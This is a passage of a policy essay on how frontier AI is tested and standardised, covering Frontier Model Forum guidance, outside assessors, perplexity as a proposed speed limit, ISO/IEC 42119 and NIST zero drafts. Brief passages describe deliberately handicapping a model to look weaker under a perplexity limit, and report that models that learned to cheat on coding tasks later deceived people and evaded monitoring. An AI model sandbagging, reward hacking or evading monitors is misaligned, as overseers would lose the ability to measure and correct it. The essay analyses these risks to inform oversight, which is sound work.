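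The advice on elicitation is more demanding. Testers should use model versions that rarely refuse, work with the engineers who trained the model, and put in as much effort as a realistic attacker would. They should also leave a margin for better techniques discovered after release. Even so, an attacker could combine a model that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, and each might pass its own bottleneck assessment.

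Threat simulations let testers avoid guessing which obstacle matters. They include uplift studies in which novices attempt a harmless imitation of the steps in a biological attack, with or without the model.

Studies with few participants can give false reassurance. If none of 20 novices with the model succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 14%. Simulations can also exaggerate the danger, because the organisers supply a laboratory and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find. Because these studies are expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically and applying the results to similar models, instead of repeating them for each release.

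Most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models, and the Forum recommends that a named decision-maker have the authority to stop a release. The Forum also says preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only once it is under way. That is a real difficulty, but testers could still register a plan and publish any changes with their reasons, as medical researchers do.

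### Whether anyone could fail

The Forum's guidance on capability assessments sets no minimum number of questions or participants, and no score at which a company must stop. It also does not require companies to use its three methods, since "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". A company could publish no results and still say it had followed the guidance.

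The Forum can reasonably say that it set out to describe a young science. A fixed score on a named benchmark would soon have been out of date, particularly on SWE-bench, which the Forum listed as commonly used.

Each developer does set thresholds in its own safety framework, by naming the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. Some frameworks list the safeguards that a model must have once it reaches a threshold, while others require a second assessment, after the company has added safeguards, to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore find the same capability in their models and make different decisions, and the Forum's guidance would not show that either was wrong.

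The Forum could set minimum requirements without naming a benchmark. For example, it could ask members to report how many people took part in a simulation, how long testers had, and which earlier model they used for comparison. These requirements would be specific enough that a company could fail to meet them, and they would go out of date slowly.

### Bringing in outside testers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that a company can give to outsiders. In confirmation, they check the company's work by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or examining the argument that leads from the results to a claim of safety. In what the Forum calls robustness, they investigate the model with different methods or attack its safeguards. In supplementation, they add expertise or staff to the company's own assessment.

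These jobs provide very different amounts of independent evidence. A biologist who helps a developer write virology questions may greatly improve the test but is not checking the developer's conclusions. The company can still truthfully say it worked with third-party experts, so readers need to know which job the experts did, what access they had, and whether they could publish their findings without the company's permission.

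The US government's test of ChatGPT Agent is a good argument for hands-on testing by outsiders. OpenAI's engineers had dismissed the flaws until the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) demonstrated an attack. A reviewer who read only the company's documents might well have accepted the engineers' reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that document review is less effective than hands-on attacks at finding new weaknesses.

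The Frontier Model Forum's definition of independence is surprisingly loose in one place. Open-ended robustness testing usually involves an outside organisation, such as METR or Apollo Research, but the Forum says it can also involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent of the teams responsible for testing and safeguards. Internal assessors can be excellent and may know the model far better than outsiders would, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

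Member firms have not agreed on how to use outside assessors. The Forum says the firms "often differ" in their aims and methods, and that assessors differ too, which makes results hard to compare. It attributes this partly to the lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. Its report describes current practices "rather than prescribed standards" and recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate". Developers decide when it is appropriate, and an outside assessor's findings would not oblige them to delay a release.

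### What rivals can tell one another

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

A trick that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a warning may let the second company fix the weakness before attackers try it there. But the Frontier Model Forum's annual report does not include the number of warnings or fixes, so readers cannot judge how much the agreement has achieved. The agreement is between the Forum's member firms, although the Forum's mandate also includes sharing with governments and civil society. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on information sharing and incidents in May.

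Trade secrets limit how much companies will share, even with outsiders they have invited in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

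That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the AI race worse. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of what it saw. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Other assessors could insist on the same terms.

Competition law also constrains industry groups. American and European rules generally allow competitors to develop technical standards together, but authorities are suspicious when rivals exchange pricing or launch plans or agree to hold back output. A shared format for reporting test results therefore carries fairly little legal risk, while an agreement not to train models beyond a certain level carries more, even if everyone's motive is safety, because it restricts what the parties can sell.

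Some information is also dangerous in itself. The Forum's scheme for biology divides test information into three tiers: what companies should make public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. In the fund's other main biology project, a research company called Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons. Release of the data was waiting for a hazard review.

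Under tiered disclosure, a company can keep a result private because publishing it would endanger the public or because it would embarrass the company, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied. An independent expert with access to the private tier could check without publishing anything dangerous.

### MLCommons and Appia

MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, builds benchmarks. The best known are MLPerf, which measures how fast AI systems run, and AILuminate, which measures their safety. Unlike a description of good practice, a benchmark produces a score that can show other people when a model does badly.

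MLCommons is also bringing its methods into formal standards. It says that two ISO/IEC documents on AI testing, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods. Because the benchmarks are examples rather than requirements, a developer could presumably follow either document without running them. The citations make it more likely that someone looking for an acceptable test will choose one from MLCommons.

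MLCommons's work on two unfinished documents could matter more. ISO/IEC 42119-8 will cover what makes a benchmark good and how to assess the quality and safety of generative AI. ISO/IEC 42003 will explain how to apply an existing standard for managing AI within an organisation, and MLCommons wants it to treat benchmarking as a continuous activity instead of a final check. An organisation that sells or promotes benchmarks has an obvious interest in both points. MLCommons also has years of experience building benchmarks, and anyone can join its working groups. It openly explains its participation by quoting the saying that "standards are made by those in the room".

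The Appia Foundation intends to write the criteria for conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. The Linux Foundation, which launched Appia on 17 June 2026, says the specifications will have two layers, one for requirements and guidance and the other to help people carry out assessments. At the launch, Appia had a white paper and a plan for these specifications.

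Companies could pass evidence down the supply chain. For example, a software firm might build a loan-assessment tool on a large developer's model and sell it to a bank. If the developer has shown that the model meets the relevant criteria, the software firm can reuse that evidence and concentrate on what it added. The bank can then reuse the evidence from both.

This could save much repeated work, but the evidence is valid only for the version and uses tested. The software firm may weaken the safeguards if it retrains the model on its own data. Connecting the model to new tools may create dangers that neither had alone. The criteria will therefore need to specify which changes invalidate the earlier evidence. Appia has taken on a version of a problem that the Network left open, which is how to test a whole system and not just the model inside it.

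The Linux Foundation named 13 founding members. Three are large AI developers: Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six are technology and industrial firms: Arm, Ericsson, Omron, Siemens, Mitsubishi Electric and Schneider Electric. The others are the payments company Mastercard and three specialists in AI compliance or risk, Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI. Half of the Forum's members had joined. Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and xAI were not on the list. Their absence may have an innocent explanation, such as a preference for other forums, but if a developer doesn't produce evidence in Appia's format, customers who build on its models have no such evidence to pass along.

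The membership is broader than the Forum's and includes companies that buy AI as well as those that sell it. Buyers have a reason to ask for criteria that a bad product would fail. Some members may have a commercial interest in assessment. For instance, the chief executive of Armilla AI argued that shared criteria would make AI easier to insure.

At the launch, Appia's founders talked mostly about ordinary products, such as systems that make decisions about loans, schools and jobs. Only OpenAI talked at length about turning practices for frontier AI into open specifications. Appia could achieve its goals and still contribute little to tests for biological weapons risks or loss of control.

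### Perplexity as a speed limit

All these groups work slowly, and none has produced a common measure of how powerful a model is. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) pointed out that his call left open how anyone would measure the pace.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should compare models by their perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin,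 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. To measure perplexity, testers give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss for one token is −ln *p*, so a confident correct prediction costs little and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all *N* tokens:

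perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. They average 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has an average loss of 0.46 and a perplexity of about 1.6.

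OpenAI reports the average loss, which it calls log-perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

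Progress towards that range has become much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

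### What perplexity leaves out

The Anthropic scientist Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to relying on it as a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, and that a limit would push companies towards other training methods while giving them time to find better ones.

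The first objection concerns reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI measures perplexity on the model before that stage. The figures below compare four OpenAI models on log-perplexity and on Anthropic's index of general capability. They come from Anthropic, as reported by 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* on the Chinese site Sina Finance.

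| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores on the index. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic's models had a similar pattern, with three versions of Claude Sonnet rising from 130 to 140 on the index while their loss hardly changed.

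The construct validity of perplexity depends on what it is used to measure. It is close to ideal for measuring how good a model's pretraining was, and it is a reasonable but incomplete indicator of general capability. Lorica notes that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that the measure has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Perplexity is a weak measure of danger because it contains no information about a model's safeguards, its behaviour or the tools it can use.

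OpenAI's version is narrow even as a measure of prediction. The company tested 13 models on text from its own internal code, so the scores mainly show how well each model predicts what OpenAI's programmers write. Other companies can't repeat the measurement without that code, and a model's score may be a poor guide to its knowledge of viruses. OpenAI admits that it used little test data, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the recent acceleration may be partly an artefact of the measurement.

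Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 30. If one divides the passage into 30 tokens and the other into 25 longer ones, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2, so the second looks worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. A neutral body could also hold a shared set of test texts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a set would be fairly easy to create (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

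Gaming is harder to prevent. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and his co-authors imagine a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite.

A company could also use a less obvious trick, making its model give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion. This would add about 0.2 to the model's log-perplexity, more than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. The company could then remove the handicap in later training. To catch this, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out any hidden ability. Some cases would be unclear, for example if a company stopped training its models to predict the next token.

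Kaplan was also concerned that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A model that learns to pursue rewards may find ways to get them that its developers didn't intend. According to 极客慢生活, Anthropic found in 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

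Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit later ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and point out that almost every proposal to slow AI down creates one. They still favour the perplexity limit, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and a flawed standard can improve. They would prefer to combine it with limits on research into better training methods.

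Much of the disagreement disappears if developers use perplexity only to help decide which models need closer testing. In April 2025, well before this dispute, the Frontier Model Forum had listed it for this purpose, alongside benchmarks, as an early signal that developers could watch during training. A misleadingly low score would then lead to some unnecessary tests. If perplexity were used to set a limit, the same error could stop a harmless model, and a misleadingly high score could let a dangerous one through.

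Kaplan and Pachocki hold fairly similar views on this, since Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that his measure misses advances outside pretraining. Anthropic's earlier *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking the share of AI research that AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to people's fears about runaway AI development, but they require more judgement and are harder to compare between companies. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company to check the measurements.

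One company answered a rival's figures with its own in just 12 days, faster than a committee would have. Pachocki conceded that publishing his figures would help competitors, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Beyond published figures, a binding limit would need somebody to hold the test data, inspect the training and rule on disputed cases, and Pachocki does not say who in his proposal. The Forum could help with the test data, but it has no power to inspect its members, and xAI and the Chinese developers were not on its membership list.

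## How a draft becomes a formal standard

A formal standards committee has to accept a project, write the text, answer comments and hold a vote, whereas an industry group can publish guidance as soon as its members agree on the wording. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) normally allows 18, 24 or 36 months for the formal process. Companies can try to influence the text at every step, but only countries vote on it at the international level.

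### From proposal to publication

Subcommittee 42 (SC 42), the international AI committee, is writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. Its parts have reached different stages, so together they show most of the procedure.

A country usually starts the process by proposing a project. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, which covers benchmarks and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). National standards bodies then tell specialists in their own countries about the proposal, as BSI, the British body, did in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. To succeed, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the full member countries that vote. At least five of them must also promise to supply experts, which prevents countries from approving work that nobody intends to do.

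A working group of experts then writes the draft. Part 7, on red teaming, entered the work programme on 15 April 2025, according to ISO/IEC. It belongs to a joint group of SC 42 and SC 7, the software engineering committee. Each country can follow the work through its own committee. For example, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* assigns Part 7 to a German group on trustworthiness. The experts formally act in a personal capacity, though their employers usually pay for their time. An engineer from an AI company can probably influence the standard more at this step than at any later one, because changing a sentence requires only the group's agreement.

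Once the working group is happy with a draft, national bodies send in comments. Each comment identifies a clause, explains the problem and proposes new wording. The working group accepts, adapts or rejects each one and records the decision. If serious disagreements remain, the committee can circulate another draft. Consensus here means that no important interest is still firmly opposed on a substantial issue, so it doesn't require everyone to agree.

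Countries then vote on the final draft. The ballot on Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, ran for eight weeks, from 9 June to 4 August 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) reminded voters on the draft's cover that national regulations might refer to such a text in the future.

Part 2 is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses when a subject is still developing. It needs the support of two-thirds of the full members that vote. An International Standard must also have no more than a quarter of all votes against it. If 30 full members vote and nobody else does, a technical specification needs 20 votes in favour and an International Standard needs 23. A country that votes no has to give technical reasons, or its vote doesn't count.

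Part 2 came out in November 2025 and costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025). The committee will later review it and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Reviews normally come after three years for a technical specification and five for a full standard.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Registered in April 2025, in development |
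| 8 | Quality and safety of generative AI that turns text into text | In development, working group has a draft |

Part 3 covers verification and validation, according to the ISO/IEC guide to the series. SC 42 has also published the guidance on neural network robustness mentioned earlier and, in 2022, a document on measuring how well AI systems classify things.

None of these documents is specifically about frontier models. Part 2 applies an existing series on software testing to AI and chooses tests according to a system's risks. Part 8 is closer to the subject, and its scope includes safety. It also includes the interpretation of results, which the Network left out of its guidance. But Part 8 covers systems that receive and produce text. An agent that breaks into a computer network does more than that, so testers would have to use Part 7 or something new.

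### The American route into SC 42

The American committee is INCITS/AI, which works out the American position in SC 42. It is part of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which is an American organisation despite its name. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits INCITS to write national standards.

Companies can join INCITS/AI and vote there as organisations. If a developer objects to a clause in the red-teaming document, its engineer can raise the matter in the international working group. If that fails, the company can try to persuade INCITS/AI to submit the objection as an American comment or to vote against the draft. But the United States has only one vote in SC 42. The committee's plenary meeting in Singapore was expected to attract more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, according to SmartCitiesWorld.

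INCITS can also write a purely American standard under ANSI's rules, which require open participation, a balance of interests and a period of public review. The committee must answer objections in writing and show any unresolved ones to its voters, who can then change their votes. An objector who thinks the committee broke the rules can appeal. A small organisation can use these protections to slow down a careless majority if it has someone with the time to do so.

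### From company frameworks to INCITS 594202x

One American project aims to turn the frontier safety framework, which companies invented for their own use, into a consensus standard. These frameworks date back to late 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The research organisation METR also wrote an introduction to such policies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

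Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, and that lawmakers increasingly include these frameworks in reporting requirements. The Forum described its members' common practices in its 2025 technical reports, and in September 2025 it urged NIST to use them.

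On 16 June 2026, ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join a new project, INCITS 594202x, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The "202x" is presumably a placeholder for the publication year. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the framework will cover the whole process of managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats.

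The project was therefore recruiting participants in June. INCITS does not appear to have released a draft for public review or held a ballot on one by early December. The call for participants came about two and a half years after the first company frameworks, and most of the formal procedure is still ahead.

The Forum has been closely involved. ANSI's announcement quotes the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, in support of the project. He was also due to moderate a session on the subject at ANSI's July summit, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. This doesn't prove that the Forum started the project or will write the text, but its reports are probably the most convenient material for a first draft, which usually determines what a committee spends its time discussing.

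Starting from existing practice makes sense because the companies have run these tests and know which instructions are workable. But the standard risks merely describing what the largest developers already do, in language as loose as the Forum's guidance on capability tests. A committee could avoid this by specifying, for example, who must approve a release and what evidence that person must see. A requirement that at least one current framework would fail would suggest that the draft goes beyond existing practice.

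If INCITS approves the standard, it will be an American one. To make it international, someone would have to propose it to SC 42, where other countries could change or reject it.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying a different way to speed up the formal route. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", texts it will offer to standards bodies as a starting point. Committees often take a long time to turn a general idea into a usable text, so a thorough draft should let them start debating the substance sooner.

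Zero drafts are meant to widen participation as well as save time. People who want to influence a normal standard often need money, patience and some knowledge of committee procedure. To contribute to a zero draft, they can email NIST in any format, and NIST will also attend listening sessions that other organisations arrange. This makes it easier for a small charity or a university department to take part, though a large company can use the same opportunities and then send engineers to the committee.

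One of the pilot's two drafts covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline of the text, defines the four terms separately. Suppose a bank orders a chatbot that must answer within two seconds and refuse to discuss other customers' accounts.

- Evaluation is the general term for judging whether the chatbot meets the criteria.
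- Verification checks it against the specification, including the two-second limit.
- Validation checks whether it meets the bank's actual needs.
- Testing is one method of evaluation, with a strictly defined procedure, such as scoring the chatbot on 500 fixed questions.

The chatbot could pass verification but fail validation if the bank's customers mostly ask about something the specification left out. People often use the two terms interchangeably, so a committee could easily waste months on an argument that is really about definitions.

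The outline also covers the limits of testing. A developer knows its model well and a customer knows how it will be used, but there may be nobody who knows both. Testers who examine only the model can miss a security weakness in the surrounding software. NIST wants reports to explain what the testers could not measure, how uncertain the results are and how long they are likely to remain valid. It also wants organisations to ensure that assessors have enough resources and independence.

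These requirements are useful, but the outline contains few instructions for particular tests. NIST planned to describe specific methods only in an appendix, if at all.

The finished draft will go to INCITS/AI. If that committee proposes it to SC 42 and SC 42 accepts it, the usual international procedure begins. NIST does not expect to maintain the text after that, and says it will have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national body. Companies that dislike NIST's version can therefore seek changes again in INCITS/AI and in the SC 42 working group, and civil society groups that won useful wording from NIST will have to defend it in both places.

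The head start has been slow. NIST took comments on the TEVV outline until 12 September 2025, but on 30 July 2026 it still listed only an outline. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, an undated set of NIST slides by Dunietz, described the agency as drafting concrete text from its outlines and the feedback on them. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reported that the first zero draft, also released in July, was about public documentation for AI. If the testing draft went to SC 42 today and took only 18 months, the standard would come out in June 2028, nearly three years after the comments on the outline.

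NIST has several drafts about testing in progress, and they are easy to confuse.

| NIST document | Subject | Latest known version | Meant for a standards body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEVV zero draft | General framework for testing AI | Outline, 2025 | Yes |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks for language models | First public draft, January 2026 | No, NIST guidance |
| AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Building an assessment around an organisation's aims | First public draft, August 2026 | No, NIST guidance |
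| SP 2400-801 | Uplift, the extra help that AI gives | First public draft, November 2026 | No, NIST guidance |

Comments on AI 200-2 closed on 6 October. In the draft, NIST again asked for views on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, so these basic terms were still unsettled a year after the outline.

The president's order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" has created another vocabulary problem. NIST now writes about "SI-driven uplift", while SC 42's titles still use "artificial intelligence". NIST wanted the zero draft's definitions to match ISO's as closely as possible, which will be harder if the two organisations use different names for the whole subject. Giella points out that developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean something else, a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

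### The NIST AI Consortium

Companies can also help with the zero draft through the NIST AI Consortium. It started work in January 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and took its current name in May 2026. Its members include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profits, and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply, and NIST expects to review applications about twice a year. Foreign organisations may join, but individuals may not. Members normally sign a cooperative research agreement that names every employee who will take part. In NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, the agency expected work to resume in earnest in August, with six task groups:

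- the TEVV zero draft;
- methods of evaluation and measurement;
- chemical and biological security;
- templates for documenting models, data and tests;
- tools for NIST's programme on the risks and impacts of AI;
- weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis, such as leaks of sensitive information.

Members of the first group can help write the testing standard before it goes to INCITS/AI. The third group could matter more for frontier models, because it will share ways of measuring risks that companies are often reluctant to discuss in public. NIST restarted it from the earlier consortium, so chemical and biological testing continues under the new name.

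The consortium is less open than the public comment process. Comments on a zero draft become part of the public record, but consortium members may describe their participation only in a paragraph that NIST has approved, and should send NIST any opinion article for clearance. NIST reasonably wants to stop companies from advertising membership as a government endorsement, and the approved paragraph states that NIST endorses no products. But these rules could make it hard for a member to complain publicly that others had weakened a draft.

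### What four groups asked for

Public comments are some of the best evidence of what companies and other groups want from a standard. The four compared here concern two documents. The Frontier Model Forum and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commented on the TEVV outline. Princeton University researchers and a coalition of civil rights groups commented on AI 800-2, the draft about benchmarks. All four submitted or published their comments on the last day of the relevant comment period.

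The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wanted the standard to include an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. It compared a frontier model with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The X-ray software has a narrow task, so its makers can list most of the ways it might fail. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its developer may not know in advance which abilities to test. The Forum recommended its own reports as sources for the guidance, especially those on capability tests and outside assessors.

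The Forum also asked NIST to explain "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. This is often the right thing to measure, because banning a model that only repeats instructions from a library book would achieve little. But the Forum would include other available applications in the comparison, which could mean rival AI models. Small increases in risk could then add up across the industry, as they can when a company compares each model only with its last one. A standard could prevent this by also requiring a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI.

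The Chamber's comments were surprisingly demanding. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, wanted adversarial testing to be a foundation of the standard instead of an optional appendix. He also called for:

- more on AI agents;
- monitoring after release;
- a common scale for the severity of problems;
- checks on where a model came from.

The lobby probably wanted a substantive standard, since it sent this list. However, Richards also stressed that standards should be voluntary and led by industry, and a company can support strict advice more comfortably if it remains free to ignore it.

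Princeton University researchers commenting on AI 800-2 asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal of evaluation. They divide it into four properties: whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, knows when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. An average score doesn't show the last of these, because an agent that formats its answer badly in one task out of ten has the same 90% success rate as one that deletes a database in one task out of ten. The researchers therefore want evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average.

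They also argue that evaluators should release transcripts of what agents did. In their own tests of simulated customer service, the transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, which the final scores alone would not have revealed.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) led the civil rights coalition of 18 signatories. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a study of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas because of race. The coalition concluded that evaluators make their most important decision at the start, when they choose what to measure. Even a carefully run test can miss discrimination that it wasn't designed to detect.

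The coalition wants to check whether a model treats people differently when only a protected characteristic, such as race, has changed, and whether apparently neutral behaviour produces worse results for a protected group. It asked for new public benchmarks in areas such as housing, lending and employment, and for advice on what to do when a test finds harm. It also wants people to review results, because manual checks in the housing study found errors that automated scoring had missed.

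The business lobby and the civil rights groups both want monitoring after release and guidance for particular sectors. The Forum is much more concerned with biological and cyber risks, while the coalition is concerned with harms that ordinary AI products may already cause. NIST could accept most of both lists, but evaluators have limited money and, under a general standard, would still have to decide which danger to test for first.

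The coalition also asked NIST to "require" several of these checks. AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance, so NIST couldn't make developers comply even if the document used that word. Enforcing the checks would take a law, a contract or a purchasing rule.

### Whether the comments changed anything

The best test of influence would be to compare each draft before and after the comments, but this is not yet possible for either document. The TEVV text was still an outline at the end of July, and no version of AI 800-2 after NIST's January release appears to be public.

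In July 2026, NIST still described the TEVV draft as a general framework that would not focus on specific methods. This is weak evidence that the Chamber will not get adversarial testing placed at the centre of the text, though NIST could still give the topic more space.

The Forum has had more success outside the zero draft. In September 2025 it asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, and nine months later INCITS was recruiting people to write a separate framework for frontier AI. NIST's November draft on uplift also covers much the same question as marginal risk. The Forum's letter may have had no effect on either development, since companies and governments had been working on both subjects for years. But the Forum has publicly supported the INCITS project, so it quite likely had some influence there.

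In its July guidance, the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, cites Princeton research led by Stephan Rabanser as a resource for testing agents (NAAIMES, 2026). Rabanser also led the study behind the Princeton comment, though the Network may well have found the research without reading the comment. Academics may influence testing faster by publishing a useful method than by asking an agency to change its text.

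The civil rights coalition has no comparable result so far. Its main proposals would add new subjects to AI 800-2, so any that NIST accepts should be easy to find in the next version.

### The speed problem

AI may change a great deal while a committee is working. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the trend continues for *t* months, the horizon grows by a factor of

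2^(*t*/3.6)

| Time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, one ballot | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| 36 months | 10 | About 1,000 times |

The best public models now have a horizon of up to 27 hours. Growth of 32 times would bring that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Growth of 1,000 times would bring it to around 13 years, which is difficult to interpret because almost no one has timed a skilled person on a single task that long.

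The trend may not last, and METR measures it largely on software tasks. But even if the doubling time lengthened to 7.2 months, the growth would be about 6 times in 18 months and 32 times in 36, enough to make a standard with fixed technical details outdated. If a committee decided today that an adequate test of an agent should include tasks of up to 40 hours, that requirement would be demanding now but quite easy for the best models by the time the standard came out.

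Past measurements show a similar pattern. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, just before the red-teaming project entered SC 42's programme. It has since grown to as much as 27 hours, although the two figures aren't perfectly comparable because METR now uses new and harder tasks.

To keep a standard from becoming outdated, people usually suggest that it contain principles and leave technical details to documents that can be updated faster. NIST takes this approach in the TEVV outline because it says the field is changing too quickly for anything more specific. For example, a rule that testers must disclose what they could not measure will still make sense in 2030.

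This reply is mostly right, but it works only if the principles are specific enough that a developer could violate them. "Use tests suited to the risk" would allow almost anything. A committee could instead require developers to repeat their dangerous-capability tests whenever a model's time horizon has doubled since the last full assessment. This rule contains no benchmark or fixed score, yet a developer could clearly break it. At the present rate of doubling, it would require a full assessment every three or four months.

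The standard also has to be connected to documents that are produced faster. ISO standards can include "normative references", which are other documents that a user must follow to comply. In the TEVV outline, NIST limited these to existing ISO documents. Under that plan, the standard could mention AI 800-2 or the Network's guidance as helpful reading, but an organisation could ignore both and still comply.

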